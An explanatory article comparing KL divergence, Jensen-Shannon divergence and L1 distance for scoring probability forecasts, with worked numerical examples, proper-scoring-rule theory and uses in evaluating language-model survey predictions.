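# Scoring forecast distributions with KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and L1 distance

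## What is compared: a forecast, a target and three measures

A distributional forecast gives a probability, or a predicted share, to every possible answer to a question. For example, a pollster might expect 50% of respondents to choose "agree", 30% "neutral" and 20% "disagree". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists weather, flood risk, renewable energy, finance and epidemiology among the fields where forecasters now routinely issue such forecasts. Researchers also get them from language models, for instance by having a model predict how the people of a country will answer a survey.

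Scoring a distributional forecast means reducing the difference between two lists of numbers, the forecast and the target, to a single number. Three common measures are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence and the L1 distance. All three are zero when the forecast matches the target exactly, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, so the winner of a forecasting contest may depend on the measure used.

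### Vectors and the simplex

A forecast over K categories is a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1, called a probability vector. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. With two categories, it is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With three, it is a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one category and whose centre is the uniform vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The forecast and the target are both points in the simplex, and each measure calculates how far apart they are in a different way.

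The comparison only makes sense if both vectors cover the same categories, as *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) states. Suppose a survey finds 45% yes, 45% no and 10% no answer, but the forecaster predicted only yes and no. The scorer can drop "no answer" and rescale the survey to (0.50, 0.50), or keep it and treat its forecast probability as zero. These two choices can produce very different scores.

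### Where the target comes from

Here p is the target and q is the forecast. The target may be a known distribution, a set of observed frequencies or a single outcome. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) has an example that can supply all three. It describes a source that picks each letter of a message independently from five letters, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Shannon chose these probabilities, so they are a known distribution. The paper also prints a typical 40-letter message from the source, in which the five letters have frequencies of 0.40, 0.05, 0.175, 0.25 and 0.125. A scorer who had only the message would have to use those frequencies as the target, and a scorer who had only its first letter would have to use the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

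Known distributions mostly come from sources that someone built. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares services that run the same language model. Some return the model's full vector of probabilities for the next word or word-piece, while others return only samples. The paper treats one sample as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The average of these vectors over many draws approaches the true vector, but a single one is a very noisy estimate of it.

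Surveys and panels of human judges supply frequencies. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which the target for each text was the share of annotators who gave it a label such as "offensive". Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that such shares are estimates, which shift with the number and weighting of respondents, the wording of the question, the order of the answers and the date.

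Single outcomes are the ordinary case in forecasting, since tomorrow's weather happens once.

### Entropy and KL divergence

KL divergence builds on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum runs over the categories, and a category with probability zero contributes nothing. Entropy is 0 when one category is certain and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K categories are equally likely. Shannon noted that choosing the base of the logarithm means choosing a unit. Base 2 gives bits, and natural logarithms give natural units, or nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits.

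Replace the p inside the logarithm with the forecast q, and the result is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Machine-learning researchers use it constantly, but it has an awkward feature as a score, which Rizzi and colleagues illustrate: a perfect forecast does not get zero. Forecasting (0.5, 0.5) when the target is (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.693, and forecasting (0.9, 0.1) when the target is (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.325. The leftover is the entropy of the target, which no forecaster can do anything about. KL divergence subtracts it:

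KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL is 0 when q equals p and has no upper limit. If the forecast gives zero probability to a category with positive target probability, the denominator of pᵢ/qᵢ is zero and KL is infinite. KL is named after S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler, who introduced it to distinguish statistical populations. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, also lists the names "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence".

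KL divergence is called directed because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. Scoring usually puts the target first, but some researchers reverse the order. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), for example, puts the predicted distribution first. A reader has to check which order each paper uses before comparing their KL scores.

When the target is a single outcome, KL reduces to −ln q for the category that occurred, which is the log score. The log score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Every proper score has an associated entropy and divergence (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011), which for the log score are Shannon entropy and KL.

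### JS divergence and L1 distance

JS divergence compares each vector with the point halfway between them, m = ½(p + q), and averages the two results:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint is at least half of p and at least half of q in every category, so neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2. JS is therefore always finite and lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693), or between 0 and 1 in bits. It reaches the maximum when no category has positive probability in both vectors. Swapping p and q does not change its value.

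Many researchers report the square root of JS divergence, called the JS distance, but the labels are inconsistent. SciPy's *jensenshannon* function returns the square root. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) abbreviates the square root as "JSD", while Rizzi and colleagues use "JSD" for the divergence. Rizzi and colleagues give the formula for the divergence, but their worked values are square roots. For the target (0.9, 0.1) and the forecast (0.7, 0.3), they report 0.1801, while the formula gives 0.0324. Wu and Bodhwani advise authors to state both the quantity and the base of the logarithm.

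Taking the square root of the JS divergence never changes the order of forecasts on one question, but it can change the order of forecasters when scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose one forecaster has a JS divergence of 0.010 on each of two questions, and another has 0 and 0.022. The first has the lower average divergence (0.010 against 0.011), but the second has the lower average JS distance (0.074 against 0.100).

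L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, needs no logarithms:

L1(p, q) = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The L1 distance runs from 0 to 2. Half of it is the total variation (TV) distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability a forecaster would have to move to make the forecast match the target. Price and colleagues give an equivalent definition, that TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the forecast and the target assign to any event, where an event is any group of categories.

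### Three forecasts and three winners

Suppose 50% of a population would choose the first answer to a question, 30% the second, 19% the third and 1% the fourth. Three forecasters, A, B and C, predict the shares. The KL and JS scores are in nats, and lower is better in every column.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | L1 | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | | | |
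| A | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0256 | 0.0077 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0209 | 0.0052 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.0048 |

The arithmetic for A is short, because A matches the target on the second and third answers and those terms vanish.

- L1 = |0.50 − 0.46| + |0.01 − 0.05| = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.
- KL = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.46) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.0417 − 0.0161 = 0.0256. Single terms of KL can be negative, though the total cannot.
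- For JS, the midpoint is (0.48, 0.30, 0.19, 0.03). The divergence of the target from it is 0.02041 − 0.01099 = 0.00942, and the divergence of A from it is −0.01958 + 0.02554 = 0.00596. Their average is 0.0077.

A ranks first on L1, B on KL and C on JS. B ranks last on L1, C on KL and A on JS, so averaging the ranks would leave a three-way tie. The rankings differ because the measures penalize the same error by different amounts, depending on how common the answer is. Changing units does not affect the rankings, because converting to bits multiplies every KL and JS score by the same factor and using TV instead of L1 halves every L1 score.

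Reversing KL changes the result. With the forecast as the first argument, A scores 0.0421, B 0.0208 and C 0.0152, so C ranks first instead of receiving an infinite penalty.

The measures can disagree, but known inequalities relate them. Kuskonmaz, Gundersen and Wisniewski (2022) list several in *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information*. JS in bits never exceeds TV, and TV never exceeds the square root of half the KL, so a low KL guarantees a low L1. B is close to the second limit, with a TV of 0.100 against a maximum of 0.102. A low L1 does not guarantee a low KL, since C has a TV of only 0.05 and an infinite KL.

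### What the choice depends on

Waghmare and Ziegel note that even proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently with infinite data, and conclude that the score has to suit the application. Collecting more data would therefore not settle which of the three forecasts is best.

The choice of measure depends largely on which errors matter to the person using the forecast. A made the rarest answer look five times as common as it is, while B got that answer exactly right but was ten points out on the most popular one. A campaign planning its advertising might mind B's error more, and a researcher looking for minority views might mind A's, or C's. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares language models' answers with national survey results, reports both L1 and KL. It treats KL as the primary measure because KL rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that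 a sizeable minority chose. Comparing the two scores then helps to show whether a model's errors are spread widely or concentrated in the minority answers.

C's zero might be a claim that nobody will give the fourth answer. If so, the claim is false and an infinite KL penalty is at least defensible. The zero might also be an accident of how C made the forecast. If C drew 50 sample answers from a model that matched the target exactly, the sample would miss the 1% answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the zero with a small positive number makes KL finite, but its value then depends on the number chosen. L1 and JS are finite without this change, but a low score on either can hide the omission. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which respondents split (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a system predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). The TV is only 0.1, although the system has left out an answer that one respondent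 in ten gave.

How to interpret a score also depends on where the target comes from. If the target is a known distribution, the whole score is the forecaster's error, but if it is a set of frequencies from a sample, part of the score comes from chance variation in the sample. For example, a forecaster who gave Shannon's true letter probabilities would still score an L1 of 0.15 against the frequencies in the 40-letter message, nearly twice A's score in the table. Likewise, if the target in the table came from a survey of 100 people, the fourth answer's 1% would be one person, and C's KL would be infinite because of that person's reply.

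The categories may also have an order. If the four answers were "never", "rarely", "often" and "always", wrongly moving ten points from "never" to "rarely" would ordinarily count as a smaller mistake than moving them to "always". L1, KL and JS don't reflect this order, since shuffling the columns of the table leaves every score unchanged. *Reward Model Perspectives* uses the JS distance for opinion questions with unordered answers and the Wasserstein-1 distance for those with ordered answers. Wasserstein-1 is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is probability moved times distance moved. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), a study of how language models predict voters' preferences, likewise uses the JS distance for attributes such as gender and Wasserstein where the size of a shift along a scale matters.

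## The case for KL divergence

The case for KL divergence begins with the log score, −ln q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to the category that occurred. Lower scores are better. I. J. Good proposed the score in 1952, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) calls it "Ignorance". Computing it requires only one outcome and the forecast's probability for that outcome. In the four-answer example, if a respondent picks the first answer, A scores −ln 0.46 = 0.777 and B scores −ln 0.40 = 0.916. If the respondent picks the second answer, B does better, with 1.050 against A's 1.204.

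Over many respondents from the same population, the average log score approaches the cross-entropy, which is the target's entropy plus KL:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy of the target in the example is 1.0694. A's average log score is 1.0950 and B's is 1.0903. Subtracting the entropy gives the KL scores in the earlier table, 0.0256 and 0.0209. C's average log score and KL are both infinite.

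The entropy is the same for everyone who forecasts the question, so ranking forecasters by average log score and ranking them by KL must agree in the long run. This matters most when nobody knows p. The true probability of rain is never observed, so a scorer can't compute the KL of a rain forecast, but can compute its log score the next morning. The rankings agree only if every forecaster answers the same questions, because someone who picks only questions with low entropy will get good log scores without any skill.

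### Code length, betting and evidence

KL has a meaning outside forecasting in at least three settings, and in each of them the number can be worked out by hand.

One argument for KL divergence comes from data compression. Shannon founded the theory of compression by asking how far a sender can shorten messages by using the frequencies of the symbols. A symbol with probability q should get a codeword of about −log₂ q bits. Suppose four answers have shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 fit these shares exactly and average 1.75 bits per answer. A sender who thinks all four answers are equally common will use two bits for each. The extra 0.25 bits per answer is the KL divergence. A sender who has the shares backwards (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2) will use three bits for the most common answer and average 2.625 bits, for a KL divergence of 0.875 bits.

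Each of the three forecasts can also be used to build a code, if the sender encodes answers in long blocks so that the average length per answer need not be a whole number of bits. The best possible code needs about 1,543 bits to record a thousand answers. A code built on A's forecast needs 37 more, and one built on B's needs 30 more. A code built on C's forecast cannot encode the fourth answer.

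The betting interpretation comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, which imagines a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable private wire. Betting everything on each tip maximizes the gambler's expected capital, but sooner or later a tip is wrong and the gambler is broke. Kelly's gambler maximizes the long-run growth rate instead. If the gambler stakes a fraction aᵢ of the capital on each outcome, and a winning dollar returns αᵢ dollars, the growth rate per bet is

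Σ pᵢ ln(aᵢαᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln aᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln αᵢ

The gambler controls only the first sum, which is largest when aᵢ = pᵢ. The best policy is therefore to spread the money in proportion to the true probabilities and ignore the posted odds. If the gambler spreads it in proportion to q instead, growth is lower by exactly KL(p‖q) per bet.

Suppose a bookmaker returns four dollars for each dollar bet on the right answer, whichever answer is right. A bettor who splits all their money among the answers in the target's proportions gains 37.3% per bet in the long run, against 33.8% for one who follows A's forecast and 34.4% for one who follows B's. After 100 bets, the first bettor will typically have about 13 times as much money as the one who follows A and 8 times as much as the one who follows B. A bettor who follows C has a 63% chance of having lost everything by then.

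Kelly noted that this reasoning applies only if the gambler can reinvest the winnings. If the gambler's wife allows a one-dollar bet each week and no reinvestment, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and KL is irrelevant. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the best strategy is to hold some money back, and the loss from a bad forecast no longer equals KL. Du adds that a forecast user who faces a known betting problem could score forecasts by the money they make instead of by the log score. The betting argument therefore helps explain what a KL score means, but it doesn't prove that everyone should use one.

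The evidence interpretation requires less of the user. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether respondents come from the target distribution or from a population that matches A's forecast. Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the target by the reply's probability under the target divided by its probability under A. The multiplier is 0.50/0.46, or 1.09, for a first answer and 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, for a fourth answer. If the replies come from the target, the logarithm of this multiplier averages KL(p‖q) per reply. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 3.0, so it takes about 117 replies to build that much evidence against A and 143 against B, which is harder to distinguish from the target. A single fourth answer is enough evidence against C.

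The same arithmetic applies when the target is a table of survey frequencies. If 100 people split 50, 30, 19 and 1, their replies are 1.59 times as probable under B's forecast as under A's. The forecast with the lowest KL from the observed frequencies is always the one that makes the data most probable. Choosing a model by its average log score therefore amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting statistical models (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012, *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*). Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that, with more than two categories, the log score is the only proper score consistent with using Bayes factors (ratios like the 1.59 above) to decide how much weight to give each of several experts.

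### The only proper score that ignores what did not happen

The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the category that occurred, a property statisticians call locality. Most proper scores are not local. The quadratic, or Brier, score, for example, sums the squared differences between the forecast and a vector with a 1 for the category that occurred and 0s elsewhere, so it also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other categories.

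With three or more categories, the log score is essentially the only score that is both local and proper. The standard reference is Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), though Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved a version in 1966. As Dawid and colleagues state the theorem, the score must have the form a(x) − λ ln qₓ, where x is the category that occurred and λ is positive. The term a(x) is the same for every forecaster, so it can't affect their ranking.

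The proof is short if the score is smooth. Let f(q) be the score for giving probability q to the category that occurred. With three categories, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects

p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(q₃), where q₃ = 1 − q₁ − q₂

A proper score must have its smallest expected value at q = p. Setting the derivatives to zero there gives p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) = p₃f′(p₃). Since this has to hold for every possible p, x·f′(x) must be constant, so f(x) must be a multiple of ln x plus a constant. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) shows that f doesn't need to be smooth, as long as a higher probability on the outcome always gives a better score.

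The argument fails with two categories because the condition becomes p·f′(p) = (1 − p)·f′(1 − p), which many functions satisfy, including f(q) = (1 − q)². This is the quadratic score, which is local for two categories because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

The theorem supports KL only if locality is desirable, and McCutcheon gives an example to show that it is. Someone tosses a coin and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die. Both the coin and the die may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives "tails then six" 0.1 and "tails then another number" 0.2, while Beatrice gives each 0.15. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy's quadratic score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Lower is better, so Amy scores worse because of her opinion about a die that wasn't rolled. Both get a log score of 0.357.

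A nonlocal score can favour the forecaster who gave the outcome less probability. Suppose one student assigns probabilities (0.40, 0.60, 0) to three exam answers, another assigns (0.35, 0.325, 0.325), and the first answer is right. Their quadratic scores are 0.720 and 0.634, and lower is better, so the second student wins. Bickel remarks that students are likely to think this unfair. People who forecast ordered quantities often prefer nonlocal scores, because they want to give credit for near misses.

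### Splitting and merging categories

KL also has a chain rule. If a scorer merges categories into groups, the KL divergence over the original categories equals the KL between the group totals, plus the KL within each group weighted by the probability the target assigns to that group.

The rule shows where each of the three forecasts went wrong. Merging the third and fourth answers gives a target of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), with shares of 95% and 5% within the merged group.

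| | KL with answers 3 and 4 merged | KL within the merged group × 0.20 | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0052 | 0.0204 | 0.0256 |
| B | 0.0207 | 0.0002 | 0.0209 |
| C | 0.0055 | infinite | infinite |

About four-fifths of A's score comes from misjudging how the last 20% divides. On the merged question, A wins, C is a close second and B is far behind. Anyone who reports a KL ranking should therefore say how finely the answers were divided into categories, since dropping a rare answer option from a survey can change the winner. This merger doesn't change the L1 scores of A, B and C.

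The chain rule also makes it practical to score forecasts with many possible outcomes. McCutcheon considers a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which has 2⁶³ possible sets of results, far too many for anyone to write down a full forecast. With the log score, a forecaster can instead give probabilities for each match once the pairing is known, and the sum of the 63 log scores equals the score of the full forecast. The quadratic score doesn't add up this way. Suppose one forecaster gives independent probabilities of 1/2 to rain in New York and 1/2 to rain in Tokyo, another gives 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. If each city is scored separately, with one squared gap per city, the quadratic scores add up to 0.500 and 0.484, so the second forecaster wins because lower scores are better. If the four combinations of weather are scored as one question, the quadratic scores are 0.750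 and 0.844, so the first wins. The log scores are 1.386 and 1.322 either way, so the second forecaster wins under both methods.

Language models produce text one word-piece at a time, so by the same chain rule, the KL between two models over a whole passage is the sum of the expected KLs at each step. Price and colleagues argue for TV in this setting, but they name the chain rule as the main reason practitioners still default to KL.

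A second uniqueness theorem concerns two families of measures. One is the f-divergences, which have the form Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL, L1 and JS all belong to this family, with f(t) = t ln t giving KL and f(t) = |t − 1| giving L1. Every f-divergence obeys the data processing inequality, so merging categories, or randomly scrambling answers in the same way for both vectors, never increases the divergence between them.

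A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function G on the simplex. Draw the flat surface that touches G at the forecast q, and measure how far G lies above that surface at the target p:

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − ∇G(q)·(p − q)

Each smooth proper score has a Bregman divergence as its expected loss, which is what a forecaster loses on average by reporting q when the true distribution is p. A Bregman divergence is the gap at p between a convex function G and its tangent plane at q. If G is Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the gap is the KL divergence. If G is Σ pᵢ², the gap is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², the expected loss under the quadratic score.

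Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, prove that KL is, up to a constant multiple, the only measure that is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence. Imre Csiszár and Shun-ichi Amari had published earlier versions for at least five and at least three categories respectively, and the 2014 proof also covers two. L1 and JS are f-divergences, so they can't be Bregman divergences, and neither is the average loss of a proper score in the way that KL is the average loss of the log score. The sum of squared differences is a Bregman divergence but not an f-divergence, and it can rise when categories are merged, even though merging removes detail. For a target of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and a forecast of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), merging the first two categories raises it from 0.06 to 0.08, while KL stays at 0.0915.

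KL stays the same in this example because the forecast is wrong by the same factor on both merged categories, so keeping them separate doesn't help distinguish the forecast from the target. Jiao and colleagues show that with three or more categories, KL is the only Bregman divergence that never changes under such mergers and relabellings. With two categories, squared differences are also unchanged. Du describes a similar invariance for forecasts of continuous quantities. For example, wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, and the gap between two forecasters' log scores is the same whether they forecast speed or power. Under other proper scores, which forecaster does better can depend on which of the two quantities they use.

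A low KL also limits the loss on other scores. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) gives conditions under which a fixed multiple of KL is at least as large as another Bregman divergence. If KL is in nats, the sum of squared differences is never more than KL. For B, the sum is 0.0150 and KL is 0.0209. A low sum of squared differences does not guarantee a low KL, as C's sum is only 0.0042.

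### Which distribution goes first

Swapping the arguments of KL moves the win from B to C, and adding the two directions gives it back to B:

| | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0256 | 0.0421 | 0.0677 |
| B | 0.0209 | 0.0208 | 0.0417 |
| C | infinite | 0.0152 | infinite |

KL(p‖q) weights each category by its target probability, so an error counts according to how often the category occurs. KL(q‖p) weights each category by its forecast probability, so A's inflated fourth answer gets a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and C's missing answer gets a weight of zero and drops out of the sum.

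Lad and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions*, describe the two directions as the expectations of two rival forecasters. Someone who believes p expects to beat someone who believes q by KL(p‖q) in average log score, while the believer in q expects to win by KL(q‖p). So the 0.0152 in the table is the margin by which C would expect to beat a perfect forecaster. It leaves out the fourth answer because C is sure that nobody will give it. This makes it a poor grade for C's forecast, because C's own beliefs determine how much each answer counts.

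The target should go first when the aim is to score a forecast, because the outcomes come from the target. The reversed order applies when the forecaster generates the data. Suppose C is a program that simulates respondents, and an observer who knows the true shares reads its replies to work out whether they come from the real population. Evidence builds up at KL(q‖p) per reply, and the observer needs about 197 replies to reach odds of 20 to 1. Each reply looks plausible by itself, so the observer can detect the program only from the long absence of fourth answers and a slight surplus of first ones. Solomon Kullback's symmetric measure, the sum of the two directions, avoids the choice between them, but it is infinite whenever either direction is.

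### Objections and replies

The usual complaint about the log score is that it can be infinite. Shuford and his co-authors proved the log score unique but thought it impossible to use in practice, since no teacher can give a student a mark of minus infinity. Reinhard Selten, who derived the quadratic score from four desirable properties in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), objected that the log score makes wrongly giving an outcome zero probability an "unforgivable sin". He also thought it too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which nobody can estimate well.

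McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who gives an event zero probability would bet against it at any odds and keep losing, so the infinite penalty is fair. The penalty for a tiny but nonzero probability is surprisingly small. If an event to which the forecaster gave one chance in a trillion occurs, the score is about 40 bits. If the true chance of a coin landing on its edge or flying out of reach is 10⁻⁵ and a forecaster says 10⁻⁵⁰, the forecast is wrong by 45 orders of magnitude, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats because the event is so rare.

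Reading a zero probability as a bet at infinite odds works well for a person stating a belief, but less well when nobody meant the zero as a belief. Price and colleagues point out that two services may run the same language model, with one choosing each word-piece from the 20 most likely and the other from the 30 most likely, or with one censoring swear words. The KL divergence between them can be infinite although users would hardly notice a difference.

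Selten's other complaint was asymmetry. If one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, he argued, the wrong one should be equally far from the truth in either case. The quadratic score has this property, and the log score does not. McCutcheon answers with an example of two independent events whose true probabilities are 1/4 and 1/2. One forecaster says 1/2 for both events and the other says 1/4 for both, so each is wrong about one event. Scored only on the event they got wrong, the two forecasters have equal expected quadratic losses, as Selten wanted. Scored on all four combinations of the two events, they have losses of 0.0625 and 0.0781, even though neither has made a further mistake. Their KL scores are 0.131 and 0.144 in both cases. Selten's symmetry can therefore disappear when the forecasters are also scored on an event they got right. That is a good argument against insisting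 on symmetry, but KL still isn't a distance, because it is asymmetric and fails the triangle inequality.

The last objection is that a KL score has no everyday unit. An L1 distance of 0.08 means that four percentage points of probability are in the wrong place, but 0.0256 nats has no such obvious meaning. Du replies that log scores can be read as ratios of probabilities. A lead of one bit means that the better forecaster gave, on average, twice as much probability to what happened. Read this way, A gave the actual outcomes 97.5% as much probability as a perfect forecaster would have, taking the geometric mean, and B gave them 97.9%. The scores can also be read as money. A forecasting market can pay forecasters b times the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, and *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* observes that b is then what the organizer pays per unit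 of information. At $100 per nat, a perfect forecaster would expect to earn $2.56 more than A on each question, and $2.09 more than B.

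## The case for Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence measures how fast evidence against a forecast builds up. C's KL is infinite because a single fourth answer rules C out. JS divergence also measures evidence, but in a game that limits how much a player can learn.

### A hidden coin and one answer

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an answer is drawn at random from the target or from the forecast. An observer who knows both distributions sees the answer but not the coin. The JS divergence is the average amount of information the answer gives the observer about the result of the toss.

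dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a manual page for a Python library, describes the same game with two urns of coloured balls. Suppose one urn is half red and half blue, and the other is half blue and half green. A red or green ball identifies the urn, while a blue ball is no help. Since half of all draws are blue, the observer learns half a bit on average, so the JS divergence is 0.5 bits, or 0.347 nats.

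The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before the draw, the probability of heads is ½. Once the observer has seen category i, it is pᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ), which equals ½ · pᵢ/mᵢ, where m is the midpoint of the two vectors. If the coin did land heads, category i has therefore multiplied the probability of the truth by pᵢ/mᵢ, a gain of ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) nats. After heads, category i turns up with probability pᵢ, so the average gain is

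Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) = KL(p‖m)

By the same argument, the average gain after tails is KL(q‖m). Heads and tails are equally likely, so the overall average gain is ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), which is the JS divergence.

The observer's uncertainty about a fair coin is ln 2 before the draw, and an answer can't remove more uncertainty than there is. JS divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, however many categories the question has. To see this in symbols, write h(r) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. Then

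JS(p, q) = ln 2 − Σ mᵢ h(pᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ))

The sum is the observer's average remaining uncertainty, which lies between 0 and ln 2. It is 0 only when the two vectors have no category in common, so that the observer can always tell the source from the category, and ln 2 only when the vectors are equal.

In the four-answer example, one answer gives very little information about the coin. A's JS divergence is 0.0077, or 1.1% of the maximum, and C's is 0.0048, or 0.7%.

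Sibson introduced the measure in 1969 as the "information radius", according to Corander, Remes and Koski's *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability* (2021). Most users now cite Lin's *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy* (1991). JS divergence is the entropy of the midpoint of p and q minus the average of their entropies. "Jensen" refers to Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that this difference is never negative.

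### Zeros and symmetry

If a forecast gives zero probability to a category with target probability pᵢ, the midpoint there is pᵢ/2, and the category adds (pᵢ/2) ln 2 to the JS divergence. C gives the fourth answer zero probability, which adds 0.0035, nearly three-quarters of C's total. Missing an answer that 10% of respondents give would add 0.035, and missing one that 30% give would add 0.104. Putting probability qᵢ on an answer that nobody gives likewise adds (qᵢ/2) ln 2.

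Finite scores are useful when both vectors contain many zeros. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked language models to spread probability over 300 US airports as travel destinations. After 20 responses, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model had given probability to only 32 to 43 of them, depending on where the traveller started. Two models that each list a few dozen airports will usually each include some that the other leaves out, which makes KL infinite in both directions. The JS divergence between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions averaged 0.36 nats, about half the maximum.

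Neither Llama model was the target in that comparison, so a symmetric measure was a natural choice. KL would have required choosing which model's distribution to put first. Symmetry is less of an advantage when one vector is the target. JS is also not a proper score for single outcomes.

With plenty of data, JS and KL can lead to the same choice of model. Corander and colleagues study simulators, such as models of competing bacterial strains, that can generate data but are too complicated to give a formula for the probability of the real data. Instead, the simulator's settings are chosen to minimize the JS divergence between the simulated and observed frequencies. They prove that, if the simulator can produce the true distribution, this method is asymptotically equivalent to maximum likelihood, which minimizes KL from the observed frequencies.

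### The square root is a true distance

A distance should obey the triangle inequality, which says that a route through a third point can't be shorter than the direct one. JS divergence breaks this rule. From (0.1, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.7) it is 0.0324, but the two steps through (0.2, 0.8) add up to only 0.0167. Its square root, the JS distance, obeys the rule. John D. Cook's *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* calculates the JS distances for the same three vectors, and the two steps add up to 0.1817, against 0.180 for the direct route. The sum of the KL divergences in both directions also breaks the rule, with 0.135 for the two steps and 0.270 for the direct route.

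When two vectors are close, doubling the gap between them roughly quadruples the JS divergence, so the divergences of two half-steps add up to only about half that of one full step. The square root of JS divergence avoids this because it is roughly proportional to the gap when the gap is small. It is harder to prove that the root satisfies the triangle inequality for gaps of every size. Osterreicher and Vajda (2003) proved this in *A New Class of Metric Divergences on Probability Spaces and Its Applicability*, for a family of measures that includes JS divergence (doubled) and TV. Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced a closely related metric in *A new metric for probability distributions*. Okamura (2025) showed in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence* that no power above one half satisfies the triangle inequality, which settled a conjecture from 2018.

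The triangle inequality limits how much an imperfect target can change a forecast's score. If a survey's frequencies are within a JS distance of 0.05 of the population's true shares, then scoring a forecast against the survey instead of the population changes its JS distance by at most 0.05. KL has no such limit. The inequality also speeds up clustering and nearest-neighbour searches, as Okamura notes, because a program can rule out some candidates without measuring their distances.

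### Bits, nats, divergences and distances

A JS score can be a divergence or a distance, and it can use natural or base-2 logarithms. For the target (0.5, 0.5) and the forecast (0.2, 0.8), the four combinations give four different scores:

| | Score | Largest possible score | 1 − score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence, nats | 0.051 | 0.693 | 0.949 |
| JS divergence, bits | 0.073 | 1 | 0.927 |
| JS distance, natural logarithms | 0.225 | 0.833 | 0.775 |
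| JS distance, base-2 logarithms | 0.270 | 1 | 0.730 |

SciPy's function returns the third of these unless the user asks for another base. It also rescales any vector that doesn't sum to 1, so a user who leaves "no answer" out of a survey's results gets a score for the rescaled shares, even if they didn't intend that. By contrast, a user of the R package philentropy reported on GitHub that its Jensen-Shannon "distance" was actually the divergence.

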